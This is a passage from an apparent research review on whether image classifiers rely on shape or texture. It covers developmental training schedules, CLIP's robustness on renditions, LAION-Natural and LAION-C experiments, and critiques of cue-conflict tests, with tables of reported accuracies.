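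Contrast mattered most. With the medium schedule, varying contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness alone and 85% for all three properties together. Lu and colleagues explain that a photograph's strong, coarse waves carry most of its global structure, while weak waves mostly carry texture. A contrast threshold removes weak waves at any scale, whereas blur removes only fine detail. The researchers trained only one network for each combination, though the differences are large.

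The researchers also presented the same range of image quality in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, shape bias was consistently lower than with the normal order. The order of training therefore contributes to shape bias beyond what ordinary augmentation provides.

Lu and colleagues used IllusionBench to test shape recognition without style-transferred objects. Its 6,874 images show scenes, such as a city or forest, whose elements form the shape of an object, such as a cat or guitar. The figures here are the share of images for which a model named the hidden shape.

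| Model | Hidden shape named |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylized images | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, fast developmental schedule | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50, slow developmental schedule | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |

The slow schedule produced by far the best result, from a network trained only on ImageNet. It also reduced the share of answers that named the scene to 20%, compared with about 60% for most other models. Training on stylized images helped little, even though it produces a high shape bias. Lu and colleagues reasonably conclude that a high score on cue-conflict images does not guarantee that a network can combine distant parts into a shape.

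The comparison with the three multimodal models is less convincing. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted these models to spot the shape, but in the prompt they print, they ask the model to act as an ImageNet classifier and choose one of 1,000 labels, without mentioning a hidden shape. A model that recognized both the forest and the cat could reasonably have named the forest, so the test measures which of the two a model reports. All three models are also out of date.

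The developmental schedule also made networks more robust to corruption. At high severities of noise, blur and weather effects, they were about twice as accurate as the conventional network. But Lu and colleagues report no results on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. A cat made of trees resembles an extreme rendition, which is encouraging, but noise training and adversarial training also raised shape bias without reliably improving recognition of drawings and toys.

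### Max-pool dilation and language guidance, 2026

Both methods are meant to change which cues a network uses without repainting its training images. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) altered an already trained network. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest response in each small window of a feature map. The researchers spread out the positions in each window to cover a wider area, left all the filters unchanged, and retrained only the final layer for each new task.

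Accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes and from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs. It fell from 54.5% to 53.6% on sketches and from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds. The loss on dogs is consistent with the network relying less on texture, but the loss on sketches is harder to explain, because sketches are the most shape-dominated of the six datasets by the researchers' own measure. The researchers infer the shift towards shape from these results and don't test it on cue-conflict images.

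In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a language model as an extra source of information about the classes. In the explicit version, the language model turns a written description of each class into a list of numbers, and training encourages the image network to treat classes as similar when their descriptions are similar. The implicit version inserts a fixed block from a language model between the image network and its final classifier.

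Both versions shifted small networks towards shape on cue-conflict images. For networks trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, explicit guidance raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 10.6% to 15.0%, and implicit guidance raised it to 12.1%. Explicit guidance also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet's test photographs by 6.9 points, more than the 4.4 points it added on ImageNet-R. The gain on ImageNet-R may therefore come mainly from better classification overall, rather than from a change in the cues the networks use.

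## Web-scale training and the question of familiar styles, from 2021

Even with the retraining methods of 2019 and 2020, a ResNet-50 still misclassified more than half of the pictures in ImageNet-R. In early 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, and its best version misclassified only 11% of the ImageNet-R pictures. On ordinary photographs, this version was no more accurate than a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Later research tried to explain CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-R. CLIP may have learned to recognise objects in styles it had not seen in training, or its training data may have included so many drawings, toys and paintings that few styles in the test were new to it.

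### Learning from captions

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder turn pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. OpenAI trained the model to pick out the text that accompanied an image from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets, according to *CLIP*, the web page that introduced it.

1. The encoders process a large batch of images and their captions.
2. The software computes how similar each image's list is to each caption's list.
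3. It turns an image's similarity scores into probabilities, one for each caption in the batch.
4. It adjusts both encoders to raise the probability of the true caption. It also does the reverse, raising the probability of the true image for each caption.

If sᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity between image i and caption j, the probability that they belong together is

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. Suppose a picture of a lighthouse scores 5 with its own caption, 3 with a caption about a windmill and 1 with a caption about a strawberry. The true caption then has a probability of about 87%, and training pushes it higher, mostly by separating lighthouses from windmills.

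To classify an image, CLIP makes the same comparison, using a phrase for each class instead of the captions. A new list of classes needs only new phrases, while an ordinary classifier would need labelled examples and a new final layer. CLIP can therefore be tested on ImageNet without having been trained on ImageNet's labels.

### The 2021 comparison

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. The table includes ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure.

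| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is also the hardest to interpret, because that dataset contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. ResNet-101 has nearly the same design, so it gets most of them wrong too. The result on ImageNet-R, where ResNet-101 makes more than five times as many errors as CLIP, doesn't have this problem.

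CLIP also did far better on ObjectNet, which consists entirely of photographs, so its advantage can't come only from familiarity with drawings. But the cause is unclear from this comparison, because CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as the ResNet, from much more varied sources, and also differed in design and training task.

Radford and his co-authors narrowed the possibilities a little by keeping CLIP's image features fixed and training a linear classifier on them with ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2. But it fell by 4.7 points on the renditions of ImageNet-R, and by between 1.9 and 3.8 points on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The new classifier had evidently learned patterns that help with ImageNet's own kind of photograph but not with the images in the other four test sets. OpenAI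 compares this to a student who revises only from past exam papers.

But the losses are small compared with CLIP's lead. Even after the adaptation, CLIP would score about 84% on ImageNet-R, more than twice the ResNet's score, so avoiding ImageNet's labels can't be the main reason for its success on renditions.

### Effective robustness

Models that classify photographs better usually classify unfamiliar images better too. A higher score on drawings may therefore reflect better classification in general rather than a special ability to handle changes of style. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that accounts for this.

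They start from two imaginary models. Model A's accuracy drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and model B's drops from 90% to 76%. Model B has the higher score on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points and model A loses only 5. To decide how much of each score is due to robustness, Taori and his co-authors ask what an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would achieve. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with standard accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

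ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

If β predicts 68% for a model like A and 79% for a model like B, then A's effective robustness is 75 − 68 = 7 points and B's is 76 − 79 = −3 points.

The researchers estimate β by fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 ordinary ImageNet networks. They first convert each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, because the converted accuracies lie close to a straight line.

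CLIP and ResNet-101 have the same standard accuracy, 76.2%. If ResNet-101 is typical of models at that accuracy, β(76.2%) on ImageNet-R is about 37.7%, and CLIP's effective robustness is 88.9 − 37.7, or about 51 points. Calculating this exactly would require both models' accuracy on photographs of the same 200 classes, but the correction couldn't remove a difference this large.

Robustness gains this large were unknown before CLIP. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on seven sets of unaltered photographs and video frames, including ObjectNet. Most techniques meant to increase robustness did not improve results beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicted. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Even then, the accurate models they highlight gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points beyond the prediction, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

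A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy falls. Taori and his co-authors therefore track relative robustness as well, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data that a technique produces. Adversarial training shows why both measures are needed, since it narrowed the gap between a ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs and on renditions while lowering both.

### The search for the cause

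*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases at test time, and the task of matching images to captions.

To test the effect of captions, they needed one set of images with both captions and ordinary labels. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. An image that ImageNet labels "payphone", for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night". The text includes the name of the ImageNet class for 94% of the images. They then trained one network on the images and captions using CLIP's method, and another network, with the same image encoder, on the images and labels.

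When the researchers plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ImageNet, both kinds of network fell on roughly the same line, so training on captions gave no extra robustness. Even the best caption-trained network was inaccurate on all three test sets, scoring 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Starting with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) confirms the main result, reporting that CLIP models trained on these images typically lose more than half their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

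Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, taking a dataset on which CLIP is robust and removing most of the language. They used about 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection. They first trained a network on the images alone, using SimCLR. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images with exactly one match, and discarded the rest of the text. Finally, they trained the network to predict the matched class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet.

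The other proposed causes did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Earlier work, including that of Taori's group, had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against dataset size as the cause. Networks trained on ImageNet with matching tasks similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness.

Using over a hundred variations of the test phrases changed CLIP's effective robustness, but only by as much as replacing some of its answers with random guesses would. Random guessing can raise effective robustness, which is a weakness of the measure, as figures from the earlier tests show. ResNet-101 scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 25.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. If random guesses replaced 26% of its answers, its scores would fall to about 56.5% and 18.7%. AlexNet also scores 56.5% on ImageNet but only 12.0% on the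 sketches. The altered ResNet-101 would therefore score almost 7 points higher than AlexNet in effective robustness, although it recognises no more sketches than before. Comparisons of effective robustness are safest between models with similar standard accuracy, like CLIP and ResNet-101.

Fang and his co-authors conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the images it was trained on, and that captions matter mainly because they make a varied dataset easy to assemble. The experiments support this well for models of modest accuracy. But they don't show whether the variety that matters is a wider range of photographs or the inclusion of drawings and toys.

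### Duplicates and familiar styles

Part of CLIP's success could come from test images that were already in its training data, since the images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also come from the web. Radford and his co-authors checked for this with a duplicate detector, comparing accuracy on test images with and without a close match in the training data.

Prasanna Mayilvahanan and others took a more direct approach in *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023). They started with about 200 million captioned web images, which were left from the public LAION-400M collection after near-duplicates had been removed. They then removed about 12 million images that closely resembled pictures in six ImageNet test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP models trained on the remaining images still did well on the tests, so close matches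 to test images explain little of CLIP's performance.

But a training image can help a network on a test even if it doesn't resemble any picture in the test. For example, if the test includes an embroidered strawberry, a network can still learn from an embroidered lighthouse how stitches represent real surfaces. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call the presence of such images domain contamination. They examined the pruned dataset from 2023 and found that at least 6.4% of its images, or 12 million, were still renditions. The pruning had removed only about a quarter of the renditions they could identify with confidence.

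### Sorting photographs from renditions

To measure the effect of familiar styles, the researchers needed a large training set without renditions. One of them used a rule based on texture to label 19,000 random images from the reduced LAION collection, at 750 to 1,000 an hour.

- Natural images keep their fine texture. Most are photographs, but realistic computer renders also count.
- Renditions have flat or simplified textures, as in sketches, paintings and graphics.
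- Ambiguous images mix the two or fit neither, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, a sculpture among real objects, or a page of text.

Two other members of the team relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

The researchers used 13,000 of the labelled images to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection. They adjusted one classifier for natural images and another for renditions until each reached 98% precision on a separate set of labelled images, meaning that 98% of the images it accepted belonged to the right group. At this level of strictness, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. From the whole collection, they selected 57 million images for LAION-Natural and 16 million for LAION-Rendition, leaving out the other 64%.

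With less strict settings, the classifiers labeled 13.9% of images in the LAION collection and 1.2% of those in ImageNet's training set as renditions. The ImageNet figure is close to the 1.3% that Volkov and colleagues found when they tagged validation images by hand. Renditions are therefore roughly ten times as common in the web training data as in ImageNet, and the web dataset is also far larger.

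The test sets were also mixed. These are the researchers' own labels for random samples of 1,000 images from seven sets.

| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| DomainNet, clipart | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| DomainNet, paintings | 101 | 795 | 104 |
| DomainNet, infographics | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
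| DomainNet, photographs | 836 | 111 | 53 |

About a tenth of DomainNet's "paintings" are photographs, and about a tenth of its "photographs" are renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list ImageNet-R among the badly contaminated sets, because their classifiers labeled 9.8% of it as natural images. The figure from hand labels is 2.2%, which is probably more accurate. Clear photographs are therefore a minor problem in ImageNet-R, and pictures that are hard to classify as either photographs or renditions are more common.

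The researchers cleaned all the test sets with the strict classifiers, which removed many correctly placed images along with the misplaced ones. ImageNet-R shrank from 30,000 images to 15,847, although about 86% of its hand-labelled sample had counted as renditions. The cleaned sets therefore contain only the most clear-cut cases.

### Training without renditions

The researchers next trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of about 57 million images each: LAION-Natural, a random sample of LAION, and two versions of LAION-Natural in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

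| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

The model trained only on natural images scored 17.81% on renditions, compared with 39.58% for the model trained on the random sample. Removing renditions and ambiguous pictures from the training data thus reduced accuracy on renditions by more than half. The loss can't be due to a smaller or generally worse training set, because accuracy on natural images rose slightly, from 36.99% to 39.72%.

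The random sample contained somewhere between 4.5 and 8 million renditions. That was enough to more than double accuracy on them.

The mixed sets suggest that accuracy fell because LAION-Natural leaves out renditions, rather than because it also leaves out ambiguous images. Adding 13 million clear renditions, and no ambiguous images, restored all the lost accuracy. Accuracy on natural images fell by less than one point.

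The model trained on natural images scored 21.98% on the original rendition tests, about four points higher than on the cleaned ones, while the score of the model trained on the random sample changed by only one point. Stray photographs and borderline pictures in the original tests had apparently made the transfer from photographs to renditions look better than it was.

The study also helps explain what Fang and colleagues meant by the choice of training images. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as models trained on the unfiltered collection. It had much less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where it was closer to networks trained on ImageNet. So a wide range of photographs is enough to produce CLIP's advantage on oddly placed objects and hard photographs, but most of its advantage on renditions depends on training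 with renditions.

### Mixing photographs and renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the ratio of renditions to natural images while keeping the total number of images fixed. They gave equal weight to accuracy on each kind and looked for the ratio with the best combined result. Their text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but the figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1. The figure's labels are 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1, which match the caption if the first number refers to renditions and the text if it refers to natural images. An even split is within both ranges, but the paper doesn't settle which kind should predominate if the split is uneven. The supply of renditions also limits the test, because with 16 million available, a mixture of three renditions to each natural image can't exceed about 21 million images.

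In another experiment they fixed the number of natural images and added renditions a few at a time. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. Networks evidently learn something from photographs that helps them with drawings, though a rendition helps much more.

### Weighing the result

The researchers conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles, but the evidence supports a milder claim. An average of 17.81% is far above chance on tests that mostly have between 200 and 1,000 classes. A model trained on almost no clear renditions also kept nearly half the accuracy of one trained on millions. The paper's discussion section fits these results better, stating that CLIP generalises slightly but much less than earlier work had assumed.

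The models were also small. All the CLIP models in the study used ViT-B/32, a base-size vision transformer that cuts images into coarse patches, and none averaged more than about 42% on the cleaned tests. Current encoders have many more parameters and learn from billions of images. The ratio between the two models' scores stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, which is a fair reason to expect a large effect at greater scale. If a ratio of 0.45 held, an encoder that now scores 96% on ImageNet-R would score about 43% without renditions in its training data, but only an experiment at that scale could confirm this extrapolation.

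The labelling rule defines natural images by their fine texture, so nearly all the training images in LAION-Natural have it, while in the rendition tests texture is mostly simplified or missing. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP transfers poorly from textured images to images with little texture. It is less informative about renditions with rich textures of their own, such as embroidery. The rule also counts a photograph as a rendition if blur or heavy editing has destroyed much of its texture, although blur is a corruption, not a surface variation.

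The study doesn't control which objects appear in each training set. If web users mostly post a certain object as clipart, removing the clipart removes most examples of the object too. This probably isn't the main cause of the drop, since accuracy on natural images of the same classes didn't fall, but it could contribute to it for particular classes.

If familiarity with renditions explains much of CLIP's strength, that strength should show most on rendition tests. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found this pattern. Networks trained with labels and fine-tuned on ImageNet did better than CLIP models on most of the ImageNet variants compared, but CLIP did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The comparison is only suggestive, because the fine-tuned networks had the advantage of training on the same list of classes.

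CLIP's 88.9% accuracy on ImageNet-R may be useful to someone sorting a collection of cartoons even if the model had seen cartoons in training. For that person, adding renditions to the training data is a simple remedy that hardly affects accuracy on photographs. Whether CLIP needs to have seen similar images matters more for images that are rare on the web. OpenAI reports that CLIP correctly labelled only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, compared with 99.75% for people, and gives this as an example of its poor generalisation to images its training data didn't cover. Digits are much simpler shapes than strawberries, so the difficulty of the task doesn't easily explain the failure.

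### LAION-C: the same question for corruptions

Web images include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs as well as drawings, so the corruptions in ImageNet-C may be just as familiar to current models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found examples of these corruptions in LAION by searching for the corruptions' names and related terms. They designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes.

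To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, they further trained a large CLIP-based classifier on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. The table gives its accuracy before and after this training, and compares the best of the 58 vision models they tested with the best of 19 people.

| Distortion | Change to the image | Before | After | Best model and best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
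| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical strokes replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar |
| Glitched | Segments and colours shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Geometric shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover it | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model well ahead |
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover it | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model well ahead |
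| Luminance checkerboard | Brightness alternates between grid cells | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model well ahead |

The large gains show that the distorted images still contain plenty of usable information, and that even a model trained on billions of web images doesn't use all of it when the distortions are missing from its training data. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, the average accuracy of the tested models stayed near or above 60% even when the distortions were strong.

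The 19 participants completed 11,400 trials, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds and then choosing one of the 16 classes within 2 seconds. Overall, the best models matched or beat the best people, whereas people were far ahead in older studies of noise. People still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Li and colleagues take the overall result as a sign that models have become better at handling unexpected images as well as familiar corruptions. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because it set the best of 58 models for each distortion against the best of only 19 people.

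The models didn't make the same mistakes as people. Agreement between people and models ranged from 0 to about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 means that they agree no more than by chance. Li and colleagues suspect that models succeed on some distortions partly by using background pixels, which would help when stickers or shapes hide the object.

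LAION-C provides weaker evidence about familiarity than the experiment with LAION-Natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the same network with and without renditions and gave both versions the same tests. Li and colleagues instead compared old corruptions with new ones, which may be harder for reasons besides being new. Training a CLIP model on web images without blur or noise and testing it on ImageNet-C would be a closer parallel to the LAION-Natural experiment.

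## Later tests of whether networks rely on texture, from 2021

Cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, remained the standard test of shape and texture after 2018. Larger and more varied training sets changed how models classify these images, as well as how they score on renditions, and some newer models classify them much as people do. But several groups came to doubt that the images measure reliance on texture at all. They built other tests, which give conflicting results about which cues an ordinary ResNet-50 uses.

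### Newer models on the cue-conflict images

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including the cue-conflict set. Vision transformers chose shape more often than most standard convolutional networks. Across five ResNet-50s, shape bias rose with each increase in the strength of adversarial training. No model reached the human level of shape bias.

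The adversarially trained networks scored high, but the stronger their training, the worse they coped with random degradation such as noise. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

Image generators used as classifiers rely on shape about as much as people do. A generative classifier measures how well an image generator can account for a picture given a description of each class, and chooses the class that fits best. On the cue-conflict images, *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* reports a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with a human average of 96%. Imagen and Stable Diffusion learn by removing noise from images, and training on noisy images is known to raise a ResNet-50's shape bias. This can't fully explain the results, because Parti works differently and scores almost as high.

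*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that joining an image encoder to a language model produces a multimodal model whose shape bias differs from the encoder's. Changing the prompt can change the bias again, but only within a limited range.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of such limits in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, using seven other pairs or triples of conflicting cues. In one test, they printed the name of one object across a picture of another. Google's open model Gemma-4-12B chose the pictured object over the word in 93.4% of cases when given a neutral question, but chose the word in 98.7% when told to go by the text.

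Prompts worked much less well on images that combined the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse photograph 79.5% of the time, while Gemma-4-12B chose it 44.1% of the time, and only 56.5% when asked for it. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the cues that prompting has little effect on are hard to recover from the features the encoder passes to the language model, which limits what a change of wording can do. Fine detail includes sharp contours as well as texture, so this result is only loosely related to the texture hypothesis.

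### Objections to the images

In 2025, Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. One is that style transfer doesn't isolate texture. In an image that gives a boat the texture of a chair, pieces of the chair's outline are visible in the "texture", so a network that labels it "chair" may have recognised a local shape.

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, so an airplane with the texture of a clock sits in a sky with the same texture. Many networks combine evidence from every part of the image, which gives the texture an advantage it would not have if it covered only the object. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* by removing the texture from the background. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 models, by about as much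 as training on stylized images raises it on the original pictures. The models had not changed, so the background accounts for a good part of the measured texture preference, but not all of it. The networks in the 2018 study still preferred texture when the researchers cut the texture to the shape of the object.

The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape, especially when they were unsure. The networks saw no icons, so this could explain some of the difference between people and networks, but not the networks' own answers.

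Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conflict test measures a network's preference for a cue, not its reliance on that cue in ordinary photographs. Other researchers have begun to adopt this distinction. For example, *The Shape of Events* (2026) cites their argument as the reason for describing its networks' higher shape bias as a shift in preference rather than a reduction in reliance on texture.

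### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much networks rely on a cue by removing it and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and altered each photograph in four ways.

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which are about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
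- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels only if their colours are similar. This smooths fur or gravel but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to grey.

Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from an alphabetical list of category names without icons. This table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

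| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

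The standard ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 27.6% when the small squares were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy the same architecture retained when the small squares were shuffled. CLIP came closest to people under every alteration.

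The scoring exaggerates the networks' weakness a little. It counted a network's answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 50%, a condition people didn't have to meet. Using each network's top category instead raised the standard ResNet-50's figure for local shape from 27.6% to 36.1%, and ConvNeXt V2's from 64.7% to 74.8%, almost the human level.

The photographs were also unusually easy, because the researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. In a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with fine shuffling. Shuffling did more harm than reducing texture in 88% of classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls. Texture therefore matters more for ImageNet's narrow classes than the 16-category test suggests.

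Burgert and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained ResNet-50s on five medical datasets and five sets of satellite and aerial photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, except those for chest X-rays, which are grey. The satellite networks lost a lot of accuracy when the filter reduced texture, and were less sensitive to shuffling than networks trained on everyday photographs. This makes sense because fields and residential areas look like patterns from above and have no typical outline. The same architecture can therefore come to rely on texture or shape, depending on what it classifies.

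### Shuffled patches and false edges

The case against the texture hypothesis rests largely on the test with shuffled image squares. A texture has much the same statistics everywhere, so a 37-pixel square of fur still shows fur after it moves. A network that used only texture should therefore lose little accuracy from the shuffling, but the standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy.

But shuffling also creates a straight false edge wherever two squares meet that were not neighbours before. BagNet-33 processes the image only in windows 33 pixels wide, so it has no access to global shape. A window that size fits inside a 37-pixel square in only 5 positions across and 5 down, so by a rough calculation only about one window in forty avoids a false edge. For a network with 9-pixel windows, about two in three would avoid one. Shuffling could therefore badly disrupt a network that uses purely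 local information, if its windows are fairly large.

To control for this, Burgert and colleagues took the two-pixel-wide strips along the false edges of a shuffled image and laid them over the original, unshuffled photograph.

| Network | 4 × 4, edges only | 4 × 4, shuffled | 8 × 8, edges only | 8 × 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
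| ConvNeXt V2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

With the 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone brought the standard ResNet-50 down to 54.0%, so they could account for nearly half of its total loss. They explain little of ConvNeXt V2's loss, because it kept 91.1% with the edges and 34.7% with the shuffling. The control is imperfect because the strips also interrupt real contours, but it shows that the rearrangement itself considerably harms performance, which is hard to reconcile with a network that uses only texture. It also shows that the 27.6% for local shape overstates how much the standard ResNet-50 depends on shape.

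### Making the alterations equally severe

Comparing the loss from shuffling with the loss from filtering is fair only if both remove a similar amount of useful information. Burgert and colleagues' own measurements show that fine shuffling left about 18% of the shape information in an image, while bilateral filtering left about 52% of the texture. The human results also suggest that shuffling removed more useful information, since people lost about 24% of their accuracy when the small squares were shuffled and only 2% when the texture was filtered.

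The ranking of the cues can reverse when a network's losses in accuracy are compared with people's. The standard ResNet-50 lost about three times as much accuracy as people did from fine shuffling, but about ten times as much from the texture filter. The second ratio is imprecise because people lost so little, but it suggests that sensitivity to texture is one of the clearest differences between that network and human viewers.

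Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They described every image by handcrafted measurements of its wave patterns in 21 regions, then found the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered photographs. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage done by an alteration is

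SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If blurring lowers J from 4 to 3, for instance, the index is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues used ordinary blur to reduce texture and smooth warping, which avoids false edges, to disrupt shape. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

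Matching the damage is an improvement, but this result still has problems. Ordinary blur softens contours as well as texture, and in Burgert and colleagues' measurements it kept 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Warping also damages local shape less than shuffling does, because a bent contour stays connected. The researchers built their scale from the same 800 photographs they used to measure the damage, which probably makes the unaltered categories look better separated than they are. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models and dataset they used. Shape appears to matter more with one pair of alterations and texture with another, so neither study settles which networks rely on more.

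### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues also compared shape with texture, but used new images and a new score. They first checked whether people can recognise the cues in the old cue-conflict images. Twenty-two participants tried to name the shape and the texture in these images, and were right about 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Kappa is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

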